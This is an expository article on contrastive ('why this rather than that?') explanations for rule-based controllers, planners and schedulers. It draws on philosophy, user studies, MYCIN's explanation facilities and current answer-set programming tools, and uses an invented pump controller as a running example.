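# Contrastive explanations for questioning a reasoning system's proposed actions

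## Why-questions, alternatives and reasoning systems: the basics

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?". It cites only what separates a result from the alternative the questioner had in mind. Philosophers and psychologists developed the idea from about 1980 as an account of how people explain things to one another. Computer scientists later applied it to software that proposes actions by reasoning from explicit rules, goals and constraints, such as industrial controllers, planners and staff schedulers. The operator, the person who must accept, change or reject a proposed action, often expected a different one and wants to know what was wrong with that alternative.

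### How a reasoning system arrives at a proposal

Reasoning systems have two main parts, as Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues explain in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020). The knowledge base stores facts and rules in symbolic form. The inference engine is a program that draws conclusions from whatever the knowledge base contains, so the same engine could control a pump or schedule hospital staff. A learned classifier stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so it has no such list of statements.

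A rule-based system uses rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this" or "if these conditions hold, do this". The engine can work forwards, finding a rule whose conditions all hold, adding the conclusion to what it already has, and repeating until nothing new follows. It can also work backwards from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that would support it. In many rule languages, the engine by convention treats a statement as false if nothing in the knowledge base supports it.

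Take an invented controller for a pump. The pump has a bypass, a side pipe that lets pressure fall while the pump keeps running, and technicians can set a maintenance lock on the bypass when they work on it. The controller has four rules:

- R1: If the pressure is high, relief is needed.
- R2: If relief is needed and the bypass is available, open the bypass.
- R3: If relief is needed and the bypass is not being opened, shut the pump.
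- R4: The bypass is available if its valve works and no maintenance lock is on.

The knowledge base also stores three facts about the present: the pressure is high, the valve works, and the maintenance lock is on. The engine derives its proposal from these facts in four steps.

1. The pressure is high, so R1 applies and the engine adds "relief is needed".
2. R4 has two conditions. The valve works, but the lock is on, so R4 does not apply. No other rule could make the bypass available, and the engine treats it as unavailable.
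3. R2 requires both a need for relief and an available bypass. Only the need for relief holds, so R2 does not apply and the engine never reaches "open the bypass".
4. R3 requires a need for relief and a bypass that is not being opened. Both conditions now hold, and the engine proposes "shut the pump".

The order matters because an engine that tried R3 before settling R2 would find that the bypass wasn't being opened yet, and would shut the pump every time the pressure rose. The trace is the record of which rules the engine tried, which fired and which failed. The operator normally sees only the last line of it. Shutting a pump can stop a whole production line, so the operator asks, "Why not open the bypass?"

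A planner produces a sequence of actions, whereas the pump controller produced only one. It takes a description of the current situation, a goal, and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. The planner searches for a sequence in which every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. Often many sequences qualify, and the planner returns the one that uses the fewest resources, the shortest one, or just the first it finds. An operator who questions one step may therefore have in mind an alternative that was possible but would have made the plan longer.

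Schedulers assign people, machines or time slots. Hard constraints rule out a schedule, while soft constraints add a penalty to it. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) describe a nurse scheduler that uses both. They wrote it in answer set programming, a rule language with default rules whose solver returns the consistent sets of conclusions, known as answer sets. The hard constraints are that every shift must have at least one nurse and no nurse may work two different shifts on one day. Understaffing a shift adds a penalty of 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so one nurse on a night shift that requires three adds 5 + (3 − 1) = 7. Splitting up a nurse's two weekly days off adds 3 points, as does ignoring a nurse's stated preference. The solver searches for the roster with the lowest total penalty, so if the only options were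 leaving one shift a single nurse short (6 points) or splitting one nurse's days off (3 points), it would split the days off.

The program's roster for February 2024 gave Howard, a nurse with no preferences on file, a night shift on the 2nd. Suppose Howard asks why. No rule in the program leads to the conclusion that he works that night. The assignment came from comparing whole rosters, and other rosters may have scored just as well.

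Real systems may combine these components. Čyras and colleagues sketch a mobile network in which data must always reach the user within 25 milliseconds. A learned model predicts that the delay will soon exceed the limit, and a rule-based program traces the likely cause to, say, a congested router port. A constraint solver then finds a path through another data centre, and a planner works out how to move the traffic there. An engineer could question any of these steps. Čyras and colleagues also warn that a modern reasoning system is hardly explainable just because it is symbolic. That seems right, because a person can understand every rule in a large knowledge base and still not see why the rules together led to one action.

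### The proposed action and the foil

A contrastive question pairs a proposed action (what the system recommends or did) with a foil (the alternative the questioner has in mind). The literature usually calls the proposed action "the fact", which is awkward for systems that also store facts.

People often leave the foil unstated, so the same words can express different questions. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and answered that banks are where the money is. The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

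The question "Why did you shut the pump?" is ambiguous in the same way. It could come from an operator who would have left the pump running and watched the gauge, or from one who would have opened the bypass. High pressure is a good answer for the first operator but useless to the second, because it is just as much a reason to open the bypass.

In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a test for a good answer, called the difference condition. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, an answer must cite a cause of the thing that happened which has no counterpart in the case of the thing that did not. Lipton's *Making a Difference* applies this to an example from another philosopher, David Lewis, who visited Monash University in Australia in 1979. Lewis went partly because he wanted to see good friends at Monash, but that doesn't explain why he chose Monash rather than Oxford,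 because he had good friends at Oxford too. Monash had also invited him, and the invitation explains the choice if Oxford had not invited him.

Lewis's own account was slightly different, in a way that matters for programming. On his view, an explanation need only cite a cause of the visit to Monash that would not have been a cause of a visit to Oxford. Lipton objects that Oxford might have sent an invitation too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not be a cause of going to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice. One also has to check that the foil lacked a matching cause. A pump controller that answered "because R3 recommends shutting the pump" would satisfy Lewis's criterion without explaining to the operator why it chose that action over the alternative.

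Some philosophers doubt that contrastive questions are a separate kind of question. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" means "why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about a compound event. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) sets out Lipton's reply that an answer to Temple's version would have to explain P in full and also explain the absence of Q, which is much more than the questioner wants. Another problem is that if the foil were merely something the actual event ruled out, whatever explained the event against one such foil would explain it against all of them. The example of Lewis's friends shows that this is false.

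Lipton lists several gaps in the difference condition. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that does not help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, and Lipton has no general rule for which absence counts as the matching one. There are usually several differences at once, and some favor opposite outcomes. The account also works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as a patient who fell ill and a patient who did not. It fits less well when the question is why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, because there is only one thermometer at one moment.

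An operator normally faces that last gap, because the system made one proposal and the foil never happened. Explicit rules help a good deal because the engine can compute what it would have concluded under other conditions, or what would follow if someone forced the foil on it, and so supply the missing half of the comparison. Questions about two actual cases also come up, such as why the controller shut the pump today when it opened the bypass last month. Miller calls these bi-factual questions and found no earlier work on explainable AI that addressed them.

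### Explanation as conversation

The difference condition concerns causes and does not cover who is asking or what they already know. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, starts from the listener. Suppose someone asks why the United States dropped an atom bomb on Japan. If they mean Japan in 1945 rather than North Korea in 1951, a fitting answer is that the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear from Japan's allies. A questioner with another contrast in mind would want a different answer. In Hilton's model, the explainer first finds out what caused the event, then tells a particular person the part that fills a gap in their knowledge.

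For the second stage Hilton borrowed the rules of cooperative talk that the philosopher Paul Grice had set out in four groups, the maxims of conversation:

- Quality: say only what you believe to be true and have evidence for.
- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

The maxims can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that a speaker may have to choose between telling the listener less than they want and telling them something without enough evidence. A reasoning system can easily satisfy Quality, at least when explaining its own reasoning, because the trace records that reasoning accurately. Quantity and Relation are harder. Printing all four steps of the pump derivation would be truthful but too long, and the problem would be far worse in a system with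 thousands of rules. The foil helps with both maxims. An operator who asks about the bypass has already granted that the pressure must come down, because opening the bypass would also lower it, so the explanation can leave out R1.

An experiment by Slugoski and colleagues supports the idea that people shape explanations in this way. Participants read a police report about George, a boy charged with assault after a fight at school. Each then explained the assault to a partner, actually one of the researchers, who supposedly knew about George's character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. Participants chose causes they thought the partner did not yet know, so their accounts of the same event varied with what the partner supposedly knew.

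The experiment reached AI researchers largely through one survey, Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which later papers cite by its journal date of 2019. Miller reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that people who built explanation software relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, although experts on a decision model are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. He drew four findings from the literature. Explanations are contrastive. People select one or two causes from a great many, with predictable biases. Causes satisfy people better than probabilities do, so a statistical generalisation explains little unless it comes with a causal account. And explanations are social, which is Hilton's point about conversation.

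Miller thinks the most important finding is that explanations are contrastive. A foil shows the system which part of its reasoning the questioner does not understand. It also reduces the work, since the system can answer without tracing every cause of its decision. Doctors could already ask "why not?" questions of MYCIN, an early medical expert system.

Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification of why-questions the survey discusses, deny that every plain "why?" implies a foil. Some people ask out of curiosity and want a full causal explanation, and a system that always guessed at a contrast would serve them badly. The survey's evidence is also limited to people explaining things to other people. Miller extends it to software by arguing that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same sort of explanation from them. This argument by analogy is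 plausible, but only experiments with actual systems can settle it.

### Contrastive and counterfactual questions

Contrastive questions are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones, partly because authors use the terms differently. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, draws a practical distinction. A contrastive question asks why the system did one thing rather than a possible alternative, while a counterfactual question is a hypothetical about something that did not happen. For example, "Why shut the pump rather than open the bypass?" is contrastive, while "What would the controller do if the pressure were normal?" is counterfactual. The answer to the second question is that no rule would call for any action.

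Other authors group these questions differently. Čyras and colleagues put "why not?" and "what if?" in a single family. Miller calls "why P rather than Q?" a counterfactual question because Q is hypothetical. His earlier survey is more precise about what is hypothetical. In a contrastive question, it is an outcome, called the foil. When philosophers use counterfactuals to decide what caused something, they imagine that a possible cause was absent and consider whether the outcome would still have occurred.

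A counterfactual can answer a contrastive question. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) gives an example with a robot that runs memory exercises. The robot is controlled by a behaviour tree, a branching structure of checks and actions that the software works through in a fixed order. The robot shows a sequence of symbols, the user repeats it wrongly, and the robot ends the task. A caregiver asks why the robot ended the task rather than repeating the sequence. The answer is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence.

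Formally, the question is why(A, B), where A is what happened, B is the foil, and the two cannot both be true. The answer is a pair ⟨R, C⟩. R is a set of true statements that explain A, here "frustration = 0.8". C is a set of pairs (J, K), where J contradicts a reason in R, K would be true if J were true, and K implies B. In the example, J is "frustration ≤ 0.7" and K is "the robot repeats the sequence".

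This format also avoids an old difficulty. Taken literally, a why-not question requires reasoning backwards, from a different outcome to what would have been different beforehand. Lipton, following Lewis, notes that such questions are vague. If a match had not lit, for example, it is unclear whether anyone would have struck it. Love and colleagues use a program that works forwards. It changes a condition, computes what the tree would then have done, and keeps the changes that lead to the foil. Several changes may qualify, so the program can return more than one answer.

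A counterfactual can also start from the foil and follow its consequences. Merhout and Inclezan give the example of a car that drove down road A, and suppose that it had taken another route. If the trip would have taken longer, the car chose road A to save time. In their nurse scheduler, the undesirable consequences are the penalties that the alternative roster would have incurred. The caregiver learns from the robot's answer what would have to change for the robot to act differently, whereas the car's answer describes the drawbacks of the alternative, which an operator needs to know when deciding whether to overrule the system.

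A counterfactual about the foil can be true without answering the question. For example, an operator told only that opening the bypass would also have lowered the pressure still does not know why the controller shut the pump. Miller complains that most AI papers on why-not questions offer counterfactuals without explicitly using the difference between what happened and the foil. Love and colleagues largely avoid this problem by pairing every hypothetical condition with the actual one it replaces. Without the actual value of 0.8, the caregiver could still work out that the user's frustration was above the threshold, but not how far above.

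## Finding out which alternative the operator has in mind

A system needs to know the foil before it can work out what separates its proposal from it, and the question "Why did you shut the pump?" doesn't specify one. The system should cite high pressure to an operator who would have left the pump running, but the maintenance lock to one who would have opened the bypass. A third operator might agree that the pump had to stop but would have let the current batch finish first. The controller can explain little to that operator, because none of its four rules involves time. A system that assumes the wrong foil gives a true answer to a question the operator didn't ask.

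### What people ask about plans

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues collected questions from 15 people who did not work in planning. The participants received detailed descriptions of three planning problems and watched a short animation of a plan for each. In the first, a family of five had to cross a river under restrictions on sailing the boat. In the second, trucks and aeroplanes delivered six packages, and in the third, a robot put objects into position on a grid. Participants rewatched each animation until they ran out of questions. They noted the moment that prompted each question and their reason for asking it, if they had one.

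They produced 168 questions, of which 157 were why-questions, 6 were what-questions and 5 were how-questions. Six of the why-questions were not about the plan (one person asked why a pink square in the animation had turned green). The other 151 were contrastive by the paper's definition and local, meaning that they were about a particular decision and not how the planner works in general. That is 89.9% of the total, though the paper also gives the figure as 89.8%, apparently a rounding slip.

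Krarup and colleagues sorted the 151 questions into seven forms. The examples below paraphrase theirs, which come from an invented warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, set up shelves and move pallets.

| What the person asks | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this action missing from the plan? | 17 | Why doesn't Tom load pallet 2 at shelf 6? |
| Why is this action in the plan at all? | 75 | Why does Tom drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2? |
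| Why this action at this point rather than that one? | 35 | Why does Tom set up shelf 6 rather than load pallet 2? |
| Why are two actions in this order? | 10 | Why does Jerry unload pallet 1 before pallet 2 rather than after? |
| Why does the action happen outside a certain period rather than only within it? | 6 | Why doesn't Jerry unload pallet 2 between minutes 11 and 13 and at no other time? |
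| Why does the action not happen within a certain period? | 2 | Why doesn't Jerry unload pallet 2 at some point between minutes 11 and 13? |
| Why does the action not happen earlier or later by some amount? | 6 | Why does Tom set up shelf 1 at minute 8 rather than at least 8 minutes later? |

The two questions about minutes 11 to 13 have different foils. One rules out unloading the pallet at any other time, while the other allows a plan that unloads it both then and at other times. The difference matters for actions such as refuelling, which a robot may need to repeat.

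The 90% figure depends a good deal on how the questions were coded. A question that simply asked why an action had happened was counted as contrastive, with the foil that the action did not happen. These questions went into the largest group, the 75 about why an action was in the plan at all. But the person may have had a more specific alternative in mind. One participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, then added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. Without that second remark, the foil would have been coded as "no swap", which is not what the participant wanted. Only 35 of the 168 questions named another action to replace the one in the plan.

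So the study is good evidence that people question individual decisions, and weaker evidence about how often they have a definite alternative in mind. It is also small, and its significance test treats the 168 questions as independent, although each participant wrote about 11 of them. Participants favoured why-questions even without instructions to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan. Those instructions applied only to the second and third videos, and 65 of the 67 questions about the first video were why-questions. In the abstract of the journal version, Krarup and colleagues write more cautiously that questions about plans are "usually" contrastive.

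*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger and very different collection of 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched videos of household robots or read reports of their work. Only 9.8% were why-questions, and only 28% of those stated an explicit contrast. Participants also rated how important it was to be able to get an answer to each question, and why-questions came second to last among 12 categories. They gave the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would cope with difficulties and how it made sure it was doing things correctly. The most common questions were about simple details, such as which ingredients the robot had put in a salad.

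I think most of the gap comes from what the participants already knew.

Krarup and colleagues expected why-questions to dominate only when people know the planning problem well. Their participants had studied each puzzle in detail, whereas the household participants had seen an unfamiliar robot for about half a minute. Krarup and colleagues report the same pattern over time in a project to automate drilling. Early in development, users mainly asked general questions to check the planner's model of the task, and once they trusted it they asked about particular actions. An operator who runs the same plant every day is probably closer to that later stage.

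### How people infer an unstated foil

Nearly three quarters of the why-questions in the household collection did not state the foil, so whoever answers has to infer it. People are good at this, according to the literature Miller surveyed, although no single foil is certain to be right for a given question. Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people infer the foil.

The researchers wrote five scenarios in three versions each, for a total of 15 three-sentence vignettes. In one, a room is hot and Frank wants it cooler. Turning on the air conditioning would work, but opening the window would not help much. Sally opens the window, and someone asks her why.

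Besch and Gerstenberg divided 200 participants into four groups of about 50, and everyone read all 15 vignettes. One group chose what the questioner meant from three possible contrasts. The other groups never saw that question. Each of them chose among three events in answer to one of these questions:

- **Prior expectation:** What could happen next? (This group did not learn what the person went on to do.)
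- **Closeness:** Which alternative is closest to what happened?
- **Hindsight expectation:** What could have happened instead?

The researchers then checked how well each group's answers predicted the foils that the first group had chosen. Hindsight expectation accounted for 67% of the variation (R² = .67), compared with 37% for closeness and 33% for prior expectation. Combining all three raised the figure only to 72%. In a second analysis, of individual choices instead of percentages, prior expectation predicted the foils worse than treating all three options as equally likely.

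The story about the window suggests why hindsight does better. Before anyone acts, Frank seems the most likely to do something, because he wants cooler air. Once readers know that Sally opened the window, they can infer that she was also hot or wanted to do Frank a favour. The natural foil is then Sally turning on the air conditioning.

The result is less surprising than it looks from the numbers, since "what could have happened instead?" is nearly a definition of a foil. Answers to that question also correlated strongly with answers about what could happen next (r = .86), which makes the two hard to separate. The finding is still useful to a designer, because a program that guesses the foil by predicting what the operator expected beforehand will often guess wrong if it ignores what the operator has since learned from the proposal.

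Besch and Gerstenberg put the same questions to four language models, sampling 50 answers per vignette in each condition. They compared each model's most frequent choice of foil with the most common human choice:

| Model | Vignettes matching the most common human choice | Variation in the model's foil choices explained by its own hindsight judgments (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | .31 |
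| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | .37 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | .16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | .03 |

With three options, random choice would match about 5 of the 15, so the two small models did little or no better than chance. Even the two larger ones chose foils that fitted their own hindsight judgments much less closely than people's choices did. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and had to reply with a single letter, so newer models with room to reason may well do better. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people talking to a chatbot may need to state the foil.

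The experiment was easier than an operator's situation because participants chose from a ready-made list of foils and were told to assume that the questioner knew everything they did. Operators often lack some fact that the system has. If the pump controller looked for likely foils by listing every action its rules allowed at that moment, it would leave out the bypass, which the lock had ruled out. But an operator who didn't know about the lock would see the bypass as the obvious thing to do. The list of candidates therefore has to include actions that failed one of their conditions.

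### Ways of obtaining the foil

Guessing the alternative takes no effort from the operator. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that a robot asked why it chose an orange could look at which other fruit was on the table. But a wrong guess is hard to spot, because the answer is still accurate. An operator who was thinking of the bypass and hears only that the pressure was high may conclude that the controller has no rule for the bypass. If the answer names the foil ("rather than leaving the pump running"), the operator can see the misunderstanding. Besch and Gerstenberg suspect that people favour foils they can easily explain, and a program that ranked foils by how readily it could compute an answer would have the same bias. Winikoff avoids choosing a foil by combining the answers for every valid one, which makes the explanation longer.

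Pointing is almost as easy. The operator clicks on an action in the displayed plan, without needing to know what the system calls it. The click shows which action they are questioning but not what they would have preferred, so the software has to supply a default. If that default is the one in Krarup and colleagues' coding rule, that the action does not happen, clicking on "shut the pump" produces the high-pressure answer again. The operator also can't click on an action that isn't in the plan, which would have been a problem for the 17 questions about missing actions.

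A system can also ask back: "Rather than leaving it running, or rather than opening the bypass?" This adds one more exchange, which hardly matters when the operator is reviewing next month's roster but may matter a lot during an alarm. Asking back goes wrong when the operator's foil is not among the options. Someone who wanted to finish the batch first might pick "leaving it running" as the nearest match and get an answer about the wrong foil. Asking back works well after the operator clicks on an action, since the system then needs to offer only the alternatives to that action and a way to enter something else.

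Question templates let the operator specify a precise foil. In Krarup and colleagues' interface, the user picks one of the seven forms and fills in the action, the objects and any times. The program can then turn the completed question directly into a constraint on the planner. This requires more work from the operator, who has to find the form that fits and use the system's own names for everything. In a trial with 20 people, those with the full version of the interface asked an average of 5.1 questions in about 24 minutes. Across the trial, people most often used the two simplest forms, which add or remove an action.

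Some questions fit no template. A user might ask why a pallet took too long to get from one shelf to another, but the warehouse model cannot limit the time between two actions. Krarup and colleagues suggest asking a series of narrower questions instead, but the user has to work out which ones. The templates also assume that the foil is another way the same plan could have gone, so none of the seven can express what Miller calls a bi-factual question, which compares two actual cases.

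An operator with a fuller alternative in mind can enter part of it. *RADAR-X* (2020) describes a planning interface for fire emergencies in which a commander lists some preferred actions and their order, leaving the rest open. The commander can express several changes at once this way, but has to do some of the planning. The foil may also remain unclear, since many complete plans may contain those actions. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the system fills in the gaps in one possible way, and the user adds detail if that was not what they meant.

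An operator who can type a question in ordinary language needs neither the system's vocabulary nor a list of forms. A language model can translate the question into a formal one, though it may pick the wrong foil. Being free to ask anything can also increase the mental effort of asking, as Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*. In their pilot study, lay users often struggled to put questions into words, asked only a narrow range of them, and used the explanations less than the researchers had intended. In response, the researchers added a component that suggests relevant questions. That should help people who don't know where to begin, but someone who accepts a suggested question may also accept a foil they would not have thought of themselves.

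## Answers taken from the record of which rules fired and which failed

Once the foil is known, a system can look for an answer in the trace it recorded while reaching its proposal. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infectious diseases, did this in the 1970s. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the Stanford team that built MYCIN, the feature began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule MYCIN was trying. The team then wrote a routine to translate the rules into English, and Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW. The group later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program.

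### WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, by trying in turn each rule that could conclude something about the organism's identity. If a rule depended on something still unknown, MYCIN made finding that out a new goal and either tried more rules or asked the doctor. Each conclusion carried a certainty factor, a number showing how strongly the rule's conditions supported it.

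The program stored all this in a history tree, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node records one goal, any question MYCIN asked the doctor, and the rules it tried. It also records whether each rule succeeded and, if not, what stopped it. A goal that arose from a rule sits below the node containing that rule. In the published example, the top goal is to identify an organism. Below it is the goal of finding the organism's category, and below that is the goal of finding out whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN had no rules for determining this, so it asked the doctor.

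In the dialogue that goes with the tree, the doctor responds to the question by typing WHY. WHY alone can mean several things, so MYCIN first states how it has interpreted it. It then moves one step up the tree and answers that the information will help determine the organism's category. It also prints Rule 37, separating the conditions already established from the one still open. MYCIN has established that the organism is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

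When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up to the next goal and shows that it needs the category to identify the organism, using Rule 3. HOW moves down the tree. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 27. When the doctor asks where the staining result came from, MYCIN replies that the doctor supplied the result in answer to question 11. The explanation stops there because no rule produced that result.

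In this dialogue, WHY lets users ask about the program's own question, not its advice. HOW is closer to what an operator wants because it shows what supports a conclusion, but it doesn't let them specify a foil.

### Why-not answers

Doctors could also type questions in English, and one published example asks why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. The program found its answer in four steps:

1. It looked up every rule that concludes anything about an organism's identity.
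2. It read the conclusions of those rules and kept the ones that name streptococcus, which left only Rule 33.
3. It checked the history tree to see what had happened to Rule 33.
4. It reported the condition that had stopped the rule.

Rule 33 requires a coccus, a spherical organism. MYCIN had already determined that this condition was false, so it had never tried the rule. The doctor then asked why it had not concluded that the organism was a coccus, and MYCIN answered that the organism was definitely a rod, which excluded every other shape.

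A conclusion can also be missing because the program never checked for it. In another example from Scott and colleagues, MYCIN had not checked whether an organism was a contaminant, because none of its goals depended on that. It had also skipped Rule 112, which would have made its reasoning circular. This matters to anyone thinking of overruling the system, because evidence against an alternative is a much better reason to reject it than a failure to check it.

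MYCIN answered this why-not question decades before AI researchers took up contrastive explanation, but the answer covered only the foil, streptococcus. It gave the reason MYCIN did not conclude streptococcus, which was that Rule 33 failed, and the doctor had to ask separately what supported *E. coli*, the leading candidate. The answer also named only one false condition, so the doctor could not tell whether Rule 33 would have succeeded if the organism had been a coccus.

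The method explains little when nothing blocked the foil. In the same case, MYCIN listed *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.74 and Bacteroides with 0.7. If the doctor had asked why it preferred *E. coli* to Bacteroides, there would have been no failure to report, because the rule supporting Bacteroides had succeeded. The preference came from how the evidence added up. MYCIN could list the evidence for each organism, but the doctor had to compare it.

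### The same method on the pump

The operator asks why the controller shut the pump instead of opening the bypass. Only rule R2 concludes "open the bypass", and the trace shows that it failed because the bypass was unavailable. Only rule R4 could have made the bypass available, and it failed because the maintenance lock was on. The lock's state is a stored fact that no rule derives, so the search stops there.

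Starting from the shutdown leads to the same place. R3 fired because the pressure called for relief and the controller was not opening the bypass, and the lock is the reason it was not. A good answer would be: "The maintenance lock is on, so the controller could not open the bypass and shut the pump instead." Most of the trace can be left out:

| Entry in the trace | Bearing on this contrast |
|---|---|
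| The pressure is high, so R1 fired | None, because either action would relieve the pressure |
| The valve works | None, because this condition favored the bypass |
| The lock is on, so R4 failed | This is the difference |
| R2 failed | Links the lock to the bypass staying closed |
| R3 fired | Links the closed bypass to the shutdown |

MYCIN's method would not work for the operator who would have left the pump running, because no rule has "leave the pump running" as its conclusion. The pump keeps running when R3 does not fire. The software would have to detect that this foil is the absence of an action, then identify what made R3 fire.

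The trace can also mislead if an engine stops checking a rule at the first false condition. Suppose the lock is on and the valve is also broken. R4 checks the valve first, so the trace would show only the valve. The operator could have it repaired and find that the controller still did not open the bypass. To confirm that a change would lead to the foil, the software has to make the change and rerun the rules.

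### What the rules leave out

A trace shows which rule blocked an action but not why anyone wrote the rule. William Clancey encountered this problem when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and found that MYCIN's explanations were of little use to them. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), he argued that the people who wrote the rules had relied on knowledge the rules did not contain: the justification for each rule, the strategy for using the rules, and the structure of the medical concepts in them.

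Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a later version of the same work, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth, but the rule includes only the child's age. A doctor needs to know the reason for the rule to judge when an exception makes sense, such as when the infection might kill the child.

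The record also leaves out strategy. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It would ask about alcoholism before steroids, for example, because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. People often chose the order of conditions within a rule deliberately, but nothing recorded their purpose.

MYCIN's knowledge base lacked structural facts, such as that *E. coli* is a bacterium. It also lacked information about how the conditions in a rule were related, which can distort a why-not answer. Rule 535 requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's writers assumed that younger patients were not alcoholics, so they added the age condition to spare the program from asking. For a patient of 16, MYCIN would report that the age condition had failed, as if age itself were evidence about the infection.

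Clancey did not want a program to print every missing step. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could extend to the chemistry of bonding, but most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug stains children's teeth. Doctors often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, and MYCIN solved problems well without knowing the reasons behind its rules. Those reasons matter most to someone deciding whether to break a rule, as an operator who can reject a proposal often must. For example, the pump's R4 treats a locked bypass as unavailable but does not include the fact that someone may be working on it.

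### Keeping a record of where the rules came from

Clancey's group rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, with the strategy and the disease hierarchies written out separately. This took many hours with the original authors, who had to work out what they had meant by their own rules. The Explainable Expert Systems project at the University of Southern California tried to avoid such reconstruction by recording the reasons as the system was built. Paris explains in *Explainable Expert Systems* that the builder of an ordinary expert system combines general knowledge into specific rules in their head, so the reasoning is lost.

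In this project, the builders instead wrote down facts about the subject and general methods for solving problems. Software called the program writer derived the specific actions from them and saved every step in a design history. One system built this way gave advice on programs in the language Lisp. It might tell a user who wanted a program that was easier to maintain to replace the command setq with setf. Both assign a value to something. A conventional system would have contained this advice as a ready-made rule, whereas the program writer derived it:

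1. The general method for improving any characteristic of a program is to apply transformations that improve it. Maintainability is a characteristic, so the goal becomes applying transformations that improve maintainability.
2. No method matches that goal directly. The stored facts divide transformations into local ones, which affect a single expression, and distributed ones, so the program writer splits the goal in two.
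3. By definition, a transformation improves maintainability if it replaces something with a construct of more general use. The program writer restates the goal for local transformations in these terms.
4. It lists the individual transformations that fit, including setq to setf, and finds a method for carrying each one out.

When a user asks why the replacement helps, the system can go back to step 3. It explains that setf can assign a value to many kinds of storage location, such as part of a list, while setq works only on simple variables. This answer is contrastive, because it names something the recommended command can do and the existing one cannot. (The project also built a component for handling follow-up questions in a dialogue.)

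Paris concedes that some programmers may not think setf makes a program easier to maintain, and argues that this makes it more important to show the reasoning. The design history ends at a definition that equates being easier to maintain with being more general, so it does not settle the dispute, but a programmer who disagrees can see exactly which assumption to reject.

The same approach would help with the pump. The builders could store the principle that nobody should move equipment while someone may be working on it, and the fact that a maintenance lock means technicians may be at work. R4's condition about the lock would follow from these. An operator who asked why the lock mattered would then know to check whether the technicians had left. However, someone has to write down the principles and keep them correct. The project's systems were demonstration-size, so they provide little evidence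 about whether this is practical for a large industrial knowledge base.

### Current tools for logic programs

Most current tools reconstruct how a program reached a conclusion and don't record why its rules exist. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, survey those for answer set programming and compare three on a small example. Under its two main rules, an old donkey that is not a musician gets sold, and any donkey that nobody sells becomes a musician. The tools explain the conclusion that a particular donkey is sold:

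- **xclingo** reports that it is a donkey and that it is old. It leaves out the condition about musicians.
- **xASP2** draws a graph that includes this condition, marking "not a musician" as an assumption.
- **s(CASP)** tries to justify that part as well. It prints that there is no evidence the donkey is a musician, because it is assumed to be sold.

The last answer is circular because the rules are circular. They allow a second solution in which the donkey is a musician and nobody sells it, so they give no reason to prefer one outcome over the other.

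xclingo's explanation of the shutdown would give high pressure as the reason relief was needed, but would omit the condition that the controller was not opening the bypass. This would be a serious problem for the pump operator, because that condition is the only one that leads to the lock. The omission follows from how xclingo defines an explanation. *Model Explanation via Support Graphs* (2023) proves that the method behind xclingo 2.0 generates exactly the explanations its definition allows, and that definition covers only statements that are true in the solution. Nemo and Soufflé, two systems for the simpler rule language Datalog, have a similar restriction. As *Evaluating a Visual Query Tracer and Builder for Learning Declarative Logic Programming* (2026) describes, they can trace any fact in their results back to the initial facts, but an action that the program never derived is not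 among those results.

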